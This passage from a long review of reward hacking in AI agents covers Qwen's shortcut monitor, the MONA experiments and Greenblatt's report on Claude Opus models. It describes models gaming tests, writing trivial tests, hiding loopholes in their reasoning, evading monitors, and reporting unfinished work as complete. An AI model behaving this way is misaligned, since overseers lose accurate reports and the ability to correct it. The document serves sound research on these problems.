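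If the model finds a working input with probability p, looking for the bug earns pr on average, so the model should stay honest when pr is greater than b. One small coding model started with a p of 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions, which included logic puzzles and school mathematics as well as coding. Honesty did not collapse in any run above the threshold.

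Below the threshold, the result depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. In one set of logic puzzles, pr started at 95% of b. Honesty fell at first in all four runs but recovered as the models got better at honest answers. In control runs, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, so improving did not increase the reward. Honesty collapsed in every control run. A shortcut can therefore lose its reward advantage as a model becomes more capable. However, when the reward for finding bugs was high enough to make pr three times b, the two coding models wrongly called about half of the correct programs buggy.

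Qwen's tests gave every passing attempt the same reward, so r and b were equal. Honest work could therefore earn more reward on average than a retrieved solution only by passing more often.

### Monitoring the agent's behaviour

The developers' second remedy was to penalise shortcuts directly. A monitor checked the record of each attempt, including the commands the agent ran, the web pages it opened and the files it changed. If the record matched a known shortcut, such as opening the original fix, the monitor reduced the reward. After each stretch of training, another agent reviewed a sample of recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the developers added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The reward then depended on both the outcome and how the agent worked.

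The team compared a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it. A pass on the tests is "clean" if the agent didn't trigger the monitor and "hacked" if it did. The last column below adds the two, giving the total a developer would see from the tests alone.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
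|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests more often on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen it. But its clean passes fell sharply late in training while its overall pass rate stayed high. *The Verification Horizon* credits the improvement to the task filter and the monitor together in its introduction, but this comparison varies only the monitor.

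The late fall in clean passes is good evidence that training on test results can make shortcuts more common, as the middle version of the argument predicts for defects. But these shortcuts did not necessarily produce defective code. An agent that copies the original fix may submit sound code, because the project's maintainers wrote and accepted that fix. The experiment therefore gives much less evidence about half-finished routines and other undetected defects. The harm from copying is that the agent learns to find fixes instead of writing them, which won't help with a problem that nobody has solved yet.

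The figures also have a weakness, because the same monitor set the penalty and labelled passes as clean. If the agent had learned to retrieve solutions in ways the monitor missed, those passes would count as clean. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automated checks for robots, recommends rescoring results with checks the model never trained on. It also warns that a one-time correction stops working after further training, because the model moves towards whatever the corrected check still gets wrong.

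### A strict evaluator kept out of training

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small coding models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 hard competition problems. The reward came from a lenient evaluator with known loopholes, plus a small amount for formatting the answer properly. A strict evaluator ran the same test inputs with those loopholes closed, but its results never affected the reward.

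In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the loopholes. Over 500 steps of training, the lenient pass rate rose for all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Telling the models not to use the loopholes delayed and reduced the behaviour but did not prevent it.

In the other version, the instructions never mentioned loopholes. The models had learned about them earlier, from about 47,000 artificial documents that also described such tricks as misconduct. The lenient pass rate again rose above the strict one for all four models, and the known loopholes explained most of the difference. Two of the models sometimes passed the strict evaluator, but mainly by storing the answers to particular test cases, so even the strict pass rate overstated how many problems they had solved.

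These two pass rates follow the same models through training, whereas SpecBench's gap between visible and held-out tests compares finished programs. The pass rates show selection happening, but in conditions that strongly favoured it. The models could rarely solve the problems honestly, so honest work received little reward, and the researchers had also taught them the loopholes. Models given the same kind of training without the documents rarely passed even the lenient evaluator, which fits the point that selection can only reinforce behaviour that already occurs.

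Hu and colleagues also compared the models' written reasoning with the code they submitted. Two of the models concealed or excused the loophole in their reasoning in about 30% of confirmed cases, and the other two did so in nearly all of them. Nothing in the reward favoured concealment. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising visible misconduct can teach a model to hide it, and the strong version of the argument depends on this kind of effect. Qwen's monitor is harder to evade than one that reads only the reasoning, because an agent can more easily leave a plan out of its reasoning than open a web page without running a command.

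An imperfect check does not always do harm. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which facts mattered in each one. They trained the model on this exact check and on several degraded versions of it, and also used the exact check to score every attempt.

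| Check used for the reward | True score before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.731 | 0.871 |
| Could not tell some related facts apart | 0.731 | 0.825 |
| Ignored irrelevant facts in the explanation | 0.731 | 0.667 |

The scores after training are averages of two runs. At the end of training, the check that did not penalize irrelevant facts gave a score of 0.940, but the true score had fallen. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. The check that confused related facts still ranked most good explanations above bad ones, so the model improved almost as much as it did with the exact check.

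Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each check preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted the kind of problem training would produce, but they did not reliably predict its size. A developer could make similar measurements for a test suite, but only by comparing it with a better check, which long projects usually lack.

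### An agent that grades long tasks

The Qwen Team faced this problem on tasks where an agent writes a whole project from a specification. A project may need hundreds of tests, and different designs can fail in different ways, so the team used another agent as the grader. The grader turns the specification into a checklist, examines and runs the code, and gives an overall score.

To test the grader, the team took 104 projects and collected up to four attempts at each from several models. They then compared the grader's scores with the results of the projects' original tests. Early versions of the grader often read the code without running it, or tested separate functions without checking that the whole program worked. Some repaired the code before grading it or dismissed failed tests. The team rewrote the instructions to prevent these mistakes, and the share of projects on which the grader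 picked the best attempt rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A later version with more detailed rules did worse, at 59.6%.

The best grader, which used Claude Opus 4.7, picked the better of two projects 70.4% of the time. It was much less reliable at deciding whether work was good enough. Attempts that it scored 8 or higher, the passing mark, averaged only 61.5% on the original tests. Some of those tests may have required details that the specification left out, but the gap is too large to ignore. A grader can be useful for comparing projects and still approve work with many defects.

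Selecting training data by score had a modest measured benefit. A strong in-house model wrote thousands of projects, and the developers used the same model to grade them. They then trained another model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, to imitate the attempts that scored at least 8. For comparison, they also trained it on a random sample of the same size and on all the attempts. Simple filters had already removed empty or broken output from all three sets.

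| Training data | Number of attempts | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.41 |
| Random sample | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Sample chosen by the grader | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All attempts | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Training on the random sample raised the score by about 10 points without the grader, and using the grader added another 1.91. Using all the attempts produced a higher score than either, though it took more training. The 1.91-point gain is uncertain because scores varied a lot from one stage of training to the next. The model trained on all the attempts, for example, scored 23.14 after 300 steps, 21.15 after 450 and 24.75 after 600.

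This experiment also put little pressure on the grader, because the model only imitated work that the grader had already approved. With reinforcement learning, the model could try thousands of variations and learn which ones the grader wrongly accepts. Using one model as both author and grader adds a further risk, since a misunderstanding of the specification could lead it to write incorrect code and then approve it.

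### Whether checks must improve as models do

From these experiments, the Qwen Team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where "policy" means the model in training. The team argues that developers must keep improving their checks as their models improve.

The team's results support a weaker claim, that better checks help. For web pages, the team first used graders that read the code and looked at screenshots, and the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then tried a grader that clicked through each page in a browser. Code length stayed about the same, and the models did better on new tasks. But one improvement to a check does not prove that every fixed check eventually fails. The comparison of models trained with and without the behaviour monitor has the same limit, because the team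 did not compare an updated monitor with one whose list of tricks stayed the same.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two fixed graders on medical and scientific questions. The weaker grader agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of judgments, and the stronger one on 92%. A model trained with the weaker grader reached its best result after 200 steps and then declined, while a model trained with the stronger one was still improving when training ended. The stronger grader also gave credit that the panel rejected, so the model trained with it might have declined too if training had continued.

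The Qwen Team also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves as intended. The theorem gives the claim little support, because a developer has to judge only the programs that the agent writes and can refuse to reward any that the check cannot confirm.

The claim strengthens the argument about long tasks, because a developer with strong commercial reasons to trust its tests found that they became a worse guide as training went on. But it also counts against the argument, because the developer noticed the problem and corrected the reward before training ended. Similarly, *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fool the grader on search tasks, and that adding another check stopped this.

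Such a correction has to come soon enough. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that alternated a faulty check with a perfect one. Using the perfect check every ten steps got a stalled model learning again, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty check.

The correction also needs information from outside the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that no adjustment based only on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct work. Limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour does not avoid this problem. Qwen's monitor worked because its developers added their own judgment about which ways of finding a fix were legitimate.

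Users can supply another kind of outside information. The Qwen Team collected conversations between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, and used a model to classify whether each reply showed that the engineer was satisfied. After the opening requests, 20% of the engineers' replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training the model away from work that drew complaints raised its score on an internal benchmark to 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for training it to imitate all the conversations. But engineers can complain only about faults they have already noticed when they reply.

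The reply therefore works better for some faults than for others. Retrieving a solution leaves a command in the log, so a developer who spots the trick once can set the monitor to check for it. Neglected error handling leaves no such command, so someone has to find the fault in the code itself. For whole projects, Qwen's best tool for finding such faults was a grader, and the work it approved scored only 61.5% on the original tests. Gupta and Joshi found studies that audited checks for long agent tasks, but none that tested how reliable such checks remain when an agent trains against them.

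## MONA: removing the later outcome from the reward

The Qwen Team kept rewarding finished work and tried to improve the check on it. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method that instead changes which steps get credit for a good result. To test whether credit for later results causes the problem, they trained the same model on the same tasks with and without that credit.

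### Credit for a single step

Suppose an agent works through steps 1 to T, and step i earns the reward rᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step i with rᵢ and every later reward. MONA instead credits it with rᵢ and Aᵢ, an overseer's judgement of how much the step will help with the rest of the task.

| Method | What training tries to maximise at step i |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + … + r_T, on average |
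| MONA | rᵢ + Aᵢ |

The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule, but must judge each step without waiting to see how the task turns out. Under MONA, a half-finished routine that the tests never call therefore gets credit only if the overseer approves of that step at the time, whether or not the program passes its tests hours later.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. An agent trained with MONA can still gain from a single step that fools the overseer.

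Like MONA, older work on process-based supervision, such as the 2022 comparison of process- and outcome-based feedback on maths problems, rewards individual steps, but it often still credits each step with later rewards. MONA removes that credit. It draws on Christiano's proposals for agents guided by an overseer's approval, as Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper.

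### A model that writes its own tests

In the test-driven development experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and another model scored each one for validity and correctness. It then wrote the program, and the reward for this step was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, with a small penalty for long code. Neither step rewarded the model for writing tests that covered the problem well. Each problem also had ten to twenty held-out tests to measure the program's true quality.

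Both training methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the reward for the program. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model learned to write | One trivial test, repeated ten times | Varied tests, including unusual inputs |
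| Programs it learned to write | Wrong programs that passed the trivial test | Mostly working programs |
| Observed reward | High | Lower |
| True quality on held-out tests | Low | Much higher |

The ordinary method's failure was clear after about 500 steps of training. On a list-sorting problem, the model trained this way tested only whether 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It then wrote a program that passed all ten tests by returning any list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

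After 300 to 400 steps, both models still wrote reasonable programs, but their tests had begun to differ. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary model tested only single words and empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

Ordinary training favoured narrow tests because they made the next step easier. Under MONA, ten copies of a trivial test earned the same reward as ten varied tests if all were correct, so training favoured neither. MONA therefore removed the pressure behind the middle version of the argument, in which training makes defects more common, but it added no pressure towards thorough tests.

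In this experiment the model chose the tests, whereas in the 100-part example the developer decided which parts to inspect. Training taught the model to choose tests that covered very little. Agents on long projects often write tests too. If those tests count towards the reward, coverage could fall because of training as well as the size of the job.

### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, the model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

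The third used no language model. An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward. Heath (2026) calculated the camera figures below from the data that Google DeepMind released, and reported them in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

| Result after training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
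|---|---|---|
| Loans: rewarded decisions | Nearly 100% | About 70% |
| Loans: monitor penalty, from 0 to 1 | Under 0.002 | Under 0.002 |
| Camera: blocked it and pushed in both boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Camera: pushed in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

The ordinary model conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it wrote that the Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio and that the English applicant had very little to spare. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in other applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not, which confirmed that nationality affected the ordinary model's decisions.

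This result may not support the strong version of the argument, in which training favours work that hides its defects. Training rewarded the model for using nationality, but the concealment probably came from an existing habit. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

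In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training, which gives credit for later rewards, to produce a hack in which the agents took turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this and earned more, but they ended up bidding normally, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up.

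### Whether later credit caused the hacking

These comparisons are unusually well controlled, because the tasks and feedback stayed the same and only the credit for later rewards changed. Two more experiments support the same explanation. In the first, Farquhar and colleagues put the later outcome back into the approval for the loan summaries. They gave each summary to a copy of the model that was not being trained and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The hidden use of nationality returned, even though training still optimized only one step at a time.

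The other experiment started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the right behaviour from scratch. MONA therefore works at least partly by changing the agent's incentives, and not only by keeping it from discovering that it can block the camera.

The results are less informative about how often crediting actions for later outcomes causes problems outside these experiments. The researchers chose tasks with a known flaw and adjusted them until the hacking was easy to see. In the programming task, they told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write wrong solutions, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it much. They say this probably affected what it tried and learned. Both language-model tasks also had only two steps, while an agent may take thousands of actions on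 a long project.

A more important limit is that MONA does nothing to stop single-step reward hacking, as Farquhar and colleagues note. In the last step, MONA still rewarded code that passed the model's own tests, so the model could gain by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It sometimes did this, although the penalty for long code outweighed the gain. If an agent writes a whole program in one step and a fixed test suite sets the reward, the two training methods are the same.

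The experiments show that credit for later outcomes can lead an agent to weaken its own check. They do not test the simpler case in which the check is fixed and the agent neglects whatever the check does not cover. MONA could also help in that case, but only if the overseer notices the neglect when judging a step.

### What approval costs

An overseer can only approve of plans that seem good in advance. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding that move. Similarly, a coding agent might choose a strange design that makes the rest of a project much easier, but an overseer who did not see the advantage would discourage it.

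An agent trained this way can still do better than the overseer could alone. Suppose Aᵢ is the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after step i. The agent then picks the step that would be best if the expert finished the job. It could always pick the expert's own step, so on average it does at least as well as the expert and may do better. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an agent that has learned perfectly from accurate approval. The guarantee covers only the measured reward, which may differ from what the developer wants.

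MONA gives up the most where the final result is easy to judge. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. A surprising program that passes a thin test suite may be brilliant or may exploit a gap in the tests. MONA gives up some of the brilliant programs to avoid rewarding those that exploit gaps, which makes more sense the less a developer trusts the tests.

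Developers can also compromise by crediting a step with the rewards of the next few steps and using approval for everything beyond them. In the camera experiment, counting rewards from more steps usually improved performance but made hacking more likely. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, more steps could be counted before hacking appeared. Developers usually do not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so this finding gives them little guidance on where to set the limit.

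Approval can also depend on outcomes to different degrees. An overseer can ask whether a step would help them finish the task themselves, which is safe but restrictive. Or the overseer can use a prediction market to estimate how well the task will go. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, so the overseer would approve the trick without understanding it.

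Liang and colleagues used nearly the opposite remedy to MONA. Their shopping chatbots became more honest when ratings came after the purchase. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such hindsight can correct flattery but warn that it also rewards an agent for influencing what people find later. The shoppers learned the truth whatever the chatbot did, but an agent that writes a project's tests and error logs can affect whether anyone discovers its defects. The argument that later discoveries will correct training is therefore stronger when the agent cannot influence the evidence.

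In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the risks were limited and developers could still detect most reward hacking. They advised more monitoring first, but compared training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, since it can leave only the misconduct that the monitor misses.

### Thousands of steps to judge

At first sight, judging each step seems to make the coverage problem worse. If a programming job takes 5,000 steps and a reviewer needs a minute to judge each one, reviewing a single attempt would take about 83 hours.

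MONA has an advantage here, though, because it treats each step as a separate training example. A developer could judge 50 random steps, which would take 50 minutes, and train only on those. The other 4,950 would get no credit, whereas outcome-based training credits every step in a successful attempt, including those nobody examined. Judging so few steps under MONA would therefore mainly slow learning, as long as the agent cannot predict which steps the reviewer will judge. Nobody has yet tested this on long tasks.

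Sampling does not help with faults that no single step reveals. The joining and grouping routines in the SpecBench database failed when used together, but a reviewer who saw only one of them might well have approved it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition under which an agent that maximises its total step-by-step score also gets the best final result. The best action must always score higher than any action that leads to a worse result. A score based only on the latest event can break this condition because it leaves out earlier evidence that changes how good an action is. The reviewer therefore needs to know much of the project to judge even one step well.

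Omissions are even harder to catch, because if an agent never writes the code that handles a full disk, there is no faulty step to reject. The reviewer might notice only when the agent declares the work finished. Checking that claim means examining the whole program, so the coverage problem returns in the final step.

Larger steps reduce the number of judgements but make each one harder. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately. In the comments on their post, one reader asked whether a computer-using agent would learn actions that impress its judges but achieve nothing. Shah replied that the overseer could judge perhaps a hundred clicks at a time and see their immediate effect. If the overseer approved a click on the wrong link, the next good step would be to go back. This is a fair answer for mistakes that show on the screen, but it doesn't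 cover defects such as missing error handling, which don't show there.

### Automated judges and other follow-up work

Developers would probably have to use AI to judge most steps, and there is some evidence that this improves performance. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that data-analysis agents trained with step-by-step rewards got 78.73% of answers right on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, outperforming agents trained only on outcomes on both. These scores measure final answers, so they give little information about hidden faults in the analysis.

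Automated judges also give models new errors to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can learn a step judge's systematic errors, and *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes the same danger for phone-app agents, which can earn rewards without getting closer to their goal. MONA would not prevent this, because a step that fools the judge earns its reward immediately.

Training a judge cheaply, on outcome labels alone, can also bring the outcome back into the reward. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that learned to find mistakes in reasoning from 3,200 examples labelled only by their final outcome, and that scored 85.2 out of 100 on a test of this skill. But Farquhar and colleagues rule out step rewards derived from outcomes, because such a judge would give high ratings to steps that exploit a weak final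 check. The 2026 paper also reports that shortcuts in the outcome labels limited what its judge learned.

Heath tested learned approval in the camera task. Instead of perfect approval, the agent received scores from two simple models that predicted intended behaviour and hacking. In the best run it never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, and Heath mostly ran each version once. Heath points out that an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little chance to hack. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

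Caleb Biddulph, who worked on MONA, has since tried to make reward hacks easier to read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept the flawed rewards but used them to improve a model's written instructions instead of its parameters. The improved instructions described the hacks in plain language. Deleting those passages before using the model made it behave better and kept the legitimate improvements. A developer then has a few pages to inspect instead of thousands of steps, but still has to recognise the bad advice. An instruction to exploit a bug in the grader is easy to spot, but one to concentrate on the main features could pass for good engineering.

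## Greenblatt's report on long autonomous tasks

The MONA experiments used tasks with flaws the researchers had chosen in advance. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead described how commercial models behaved on his own projects. His post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the claim that the predicted pattern appears in ordinary use.

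Greenblatt mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often ran them in an orchestrator, a program in which one agent plans a large job and starts other agents to do the parts, with no person involved. By "misaligned" he means that the models don't really try to do what the user asked. In his experience, the apparent quality of their work is improving faster than its actual quality. The difference is largest on hard-to-check tasks, where neither a program nor a quick expert review can reliably tell good work from bad.

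### Unfinished work and narrow tests

On large jobs with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left some of the work undone and then reported the work as finished. Its final reports listed everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or didn't mention what it had skipped. In one small research project, Greenblatt asked it to reproduce a published finding about language models and test some variations. It skipped substantial parts without disclosing it, although he had told it to be thorough.

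The model tended to stop as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once. Opus 4.6 has a limit five times as high and left far fewer jobs badly incomplete. Greenblatt attributes this mostly to the higher limit and only partly to better behavior.

The skipped parts were typically ones where the model was likely to make a mistake and a program could not easily check the result. The models also avoided tests that might fail. Even when Greenblatt asked them to test a program from start to finish, they did it poorly, and they preferred narrow tests of single functions that were almost sure to pass. Gemini learned a more extreme form of this habit in the MONA experiment, where ordinary training led it to write one trivial test ten times. Greenblatt guesses that failed tests were associated with low reward in training, but he also thinks the models may simply have poor judgement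 about such tests.

Some omissions were simpler. One model ran a script to set up new computers and said the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. Another model wrote a set of questions meant to take several steps to answer, but the questions gave away one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked for examples, it showed him a neat sample without comment, but it named the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any issues.

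To keep the model from stopping early, Greenblatt gave it a checklist and a program that let it stop only after it printed a sentence promising that it had completed every item. The model sometimes printed the sentence when it wasn't true. It also excused omissions by citing time limits that did not exist.

### The asynchronous refactoring

One job shows several of these habits. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a Python program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model first wrote a plan that listed the changes and included an instruction to test them.

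The model then added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran only the old code. In its report, it called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility.

Greenblatt quickly checked the result and found that things didn't work. He asked the model how the program now worked, and it did not mention the missing parts. When he asked whether it had actually carried out the conversion, it said it had not. He then told it to remove the old versions and make everything asynchronous. It did only part of this and again didn't say so. He had to prompt it several more times to check whether it had finished.

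The tests covered none of the new code, so their passing gave no information about the conversion. Greenblatt suspects that the model kept some old functions because the tests called them and training had penalized it for changing tests or making them fail. If he is right, a penalty meant to stop one kind of cheating made the model worse at a job that required changing the tests.

In the comments on Greenblatt's post, another user described the same pattern with Opus 4.6. The model would add a new function beside the old one, switch some of the code to it and report that the job was complete. It had never finished the switch when the program used the old function in more than about a hundred places. It also sometimes rejected the right fix as too large and applied a patch instead. When the user made it do the right fix, that usually took less time than the patch had.

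### Write-ups that mislead reviewers

A second instance of the model can review the first one's work. Greenblatt found that this gives a reasonable picture in simple cases if he tells the reviewer to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions. It works less well on hard jobs. If the working agent starts the reviewer itself, its instructions sometimes lead to a gentler review. Reviewers often miss cheating unless he tells them what kind to look for. Occasionally a write-up convinced even a reviewer he had told to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had done.

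In one case, several agents worked in parallel to raise a numerical score, and Greenblatt asked another model to combine their approaches. One approach scored high because of blatant cheating. The model described the approaches without mentioning the cheating, and Greenblatt wasted time having it merge and tune them. When he asked whether there had been any cheating, the model immediately said yes.

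Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to progress, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Reviewers seemed to judge a project somewhat less accurately if the orchestrator had already used regular reviews to steer it. Greenblatt presumes that the work had adapted to one kind of review and that this carried over to another. This selection happened without any training, as it did in SpecBench when the AIDE search discarded a real compiler in favour of stored answers that scored higher.

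If a developer used such a reviewer to set the reward in training, a misleading write-up could receive a higher reward than an honest one, which would meet the extra condition of the strong version of the argument. Greenblatt's experience shows that write-ups can mislead AI reviewers, but he could not see which graders Anthropic had used in training.

AI reviewers are improving quickly, however. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured what share of the errors in policy research papers these reviewers find. The first reasoning models found about 30%, and eighteen months later OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in tests with a single error in each paper. But every reviewer in the benchmark is tested on the same errors, whereas a model trained against a reviewer could learn to make the errors that the reviewer still misses.

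### Poor grading as the cause

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. An agent that attempts a difficult part of a job risks an obvious failure, but it may lose nothing by skipping that part without saying so if the grader doesn't notice. Stopping early can also earn more reward, for instance if training penalises long attempts or cuts them off when they run out of space. These penalties and cutoffs have the same effect as the overruns in the 100-part example.

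Greenblatt calls the result apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. The tendency extends across many kinds of task, unlike a single learned trick such as searching a project's history for the fix. He attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of motivations that scored well in training, combined with something like wishful thinking, and doesn't think the models are carrying out a plan to deceive.

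A notice recommending the post to LessWrong readers describes these observations as support for a classic argument, much like the one Christiano and Cotra made years earlier. The argument depends on it being easier to look successful than to be successful, since equal rewards alone did not make bugs more common in Zhang's short exercises.

People who accept this account still disagree about what the models have learned. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) describes the problems in Greenblatt's post as reflexes. Its author has had the same trouble with Claude Opus, which would readily accept that the user disliked the behaviour and then continue it. A model trying to please the user, or even a careless judge, would presumably have stopped. A critic replied that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants. OpenAI has reported that partly trained versions of several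 leading models reason explicitly about what the grader wants without special prompting.

Selection could produce either a reflex or a flexible pursuit of reward, and the two may need different remedies. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Alex Mallen expects that a model that pursues reward will need little retraining once its developer improves the reward, because it mainly has to learn what now scores well. A developer might have to train out a reflex separately for each kind of task.

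### Lack of skill or selection

Greenblatt's report draws on one expert's experience with unusual work. He often gave the models very hard tasks outside ordinary programming and let them run for a long time on their own. He says the problems are more common near the limits of what a model can do, and he expects people who work closely with a model on typical software to see them much less often. He gives few numbers, but he says he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task.

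Others have had similar experiences. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, wrote a theoretical paper with Claude's help and found that it had adjusted parameters to make plots match and dropped one source of uncertainty from a graph because it thought the variations were too large. "It faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice," Schwartz wrote, in a passage that a reader of Greenblatt's post quoted.

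Sam, a commenter who works at an AI company and sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned", accepted Greenblatt's description and concluded that the behaviour was more common than he had thought. Sam finds it less worrying than deliberate scheming because it is easier to detect and measure. These accounts suggest that Greenblatt's set-up was not the only cause. They can't show how common the problem is, because people with bad experiences are more likely to respond to such a post.

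Even if overselling is common, selection may not be the cause. A worker who lacks skill or judgement also leaves out difficult parts, writes weak tests and overlooks flaws. Mallen gives two such explanations. Models may not know how to do hard-to-check work well, even when they try, because training gave them too little feedback on it. Or they may not try very hard. The first explanation resembles the weak version of the argument. Greenblatt says he often can't tell which explanation is right.

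The observations differ in how well they separate lack of skill from selection.

| Observation | If models lack skill or judgement | If training selected for apparent success |
|---|---|---|
| Problems are more common near a model's limits | Expected | Expected, since honest work succeeds less often there |
| Models skip parts that are both difficult and hard to check | Expected | Expected |
| Models name a flaw at once when asked | Surprising, unless the question gave it away | Expected |
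| Mistakes in reports nearly always favour the model | Surprising, since honest mistakes should go both ways | Expected |
| A model rejects the right fix as too large, then does it quickly when told to | Suggests poor judgement, not inability | Expected |

The quick admissions show that the models could recognise the flaws, although asking whether there are any issues is itself a hint. One model that Greenblatt asked to look for issues in faultless work kept asking him where the issue was. A model may also be good at finding flaws when told to look but poor at judging when to look. That doesn't explain the failed set-up script, because the model knew about the errors and still said the job was done.

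One-sided mistakes are harder to explain by lack of skill. Greenblatt virtually never saw a model say that it might have done a poor job. However, people oversell their work too, so models could have learned the habit from human-written text rather than from rewards.

In Greenblatt's examples, difficulty and poor checking mostly went together, so it is hard to tell whether models also skip parts that are easy but unchecked. Ma and colleagues came close to testing this. In their work, Claude left out the file needed to publish its library only when it had access to the tests, so lack of skill can't be the reason.

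Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversells less than Claude, even though it is less competent on loosely specified or hard-to-check work. If overselling came mainly from lack of skill, the less competent system should oversell more. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic may have trained its models more on tasks that are hard to grade. This is a guess based on hearsay, but a developer could test it by training copies of one model with and without such tasks. Greenblatt saw only finished models, so his observations can show that a model had detected a defect but not that training made it less likely to report it.

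### Attempts to measure the pattern

One developer ran a small experiment after an AI assistant gamed an ordinary request. The developer was improving a spam filter based on a language model and asked the assistant to add new examples to the filter's instructions. The assistant copied in the test messages that the filter was getting wrong. The test score rose, but this did not show that the filter had become better at recognising other spam.

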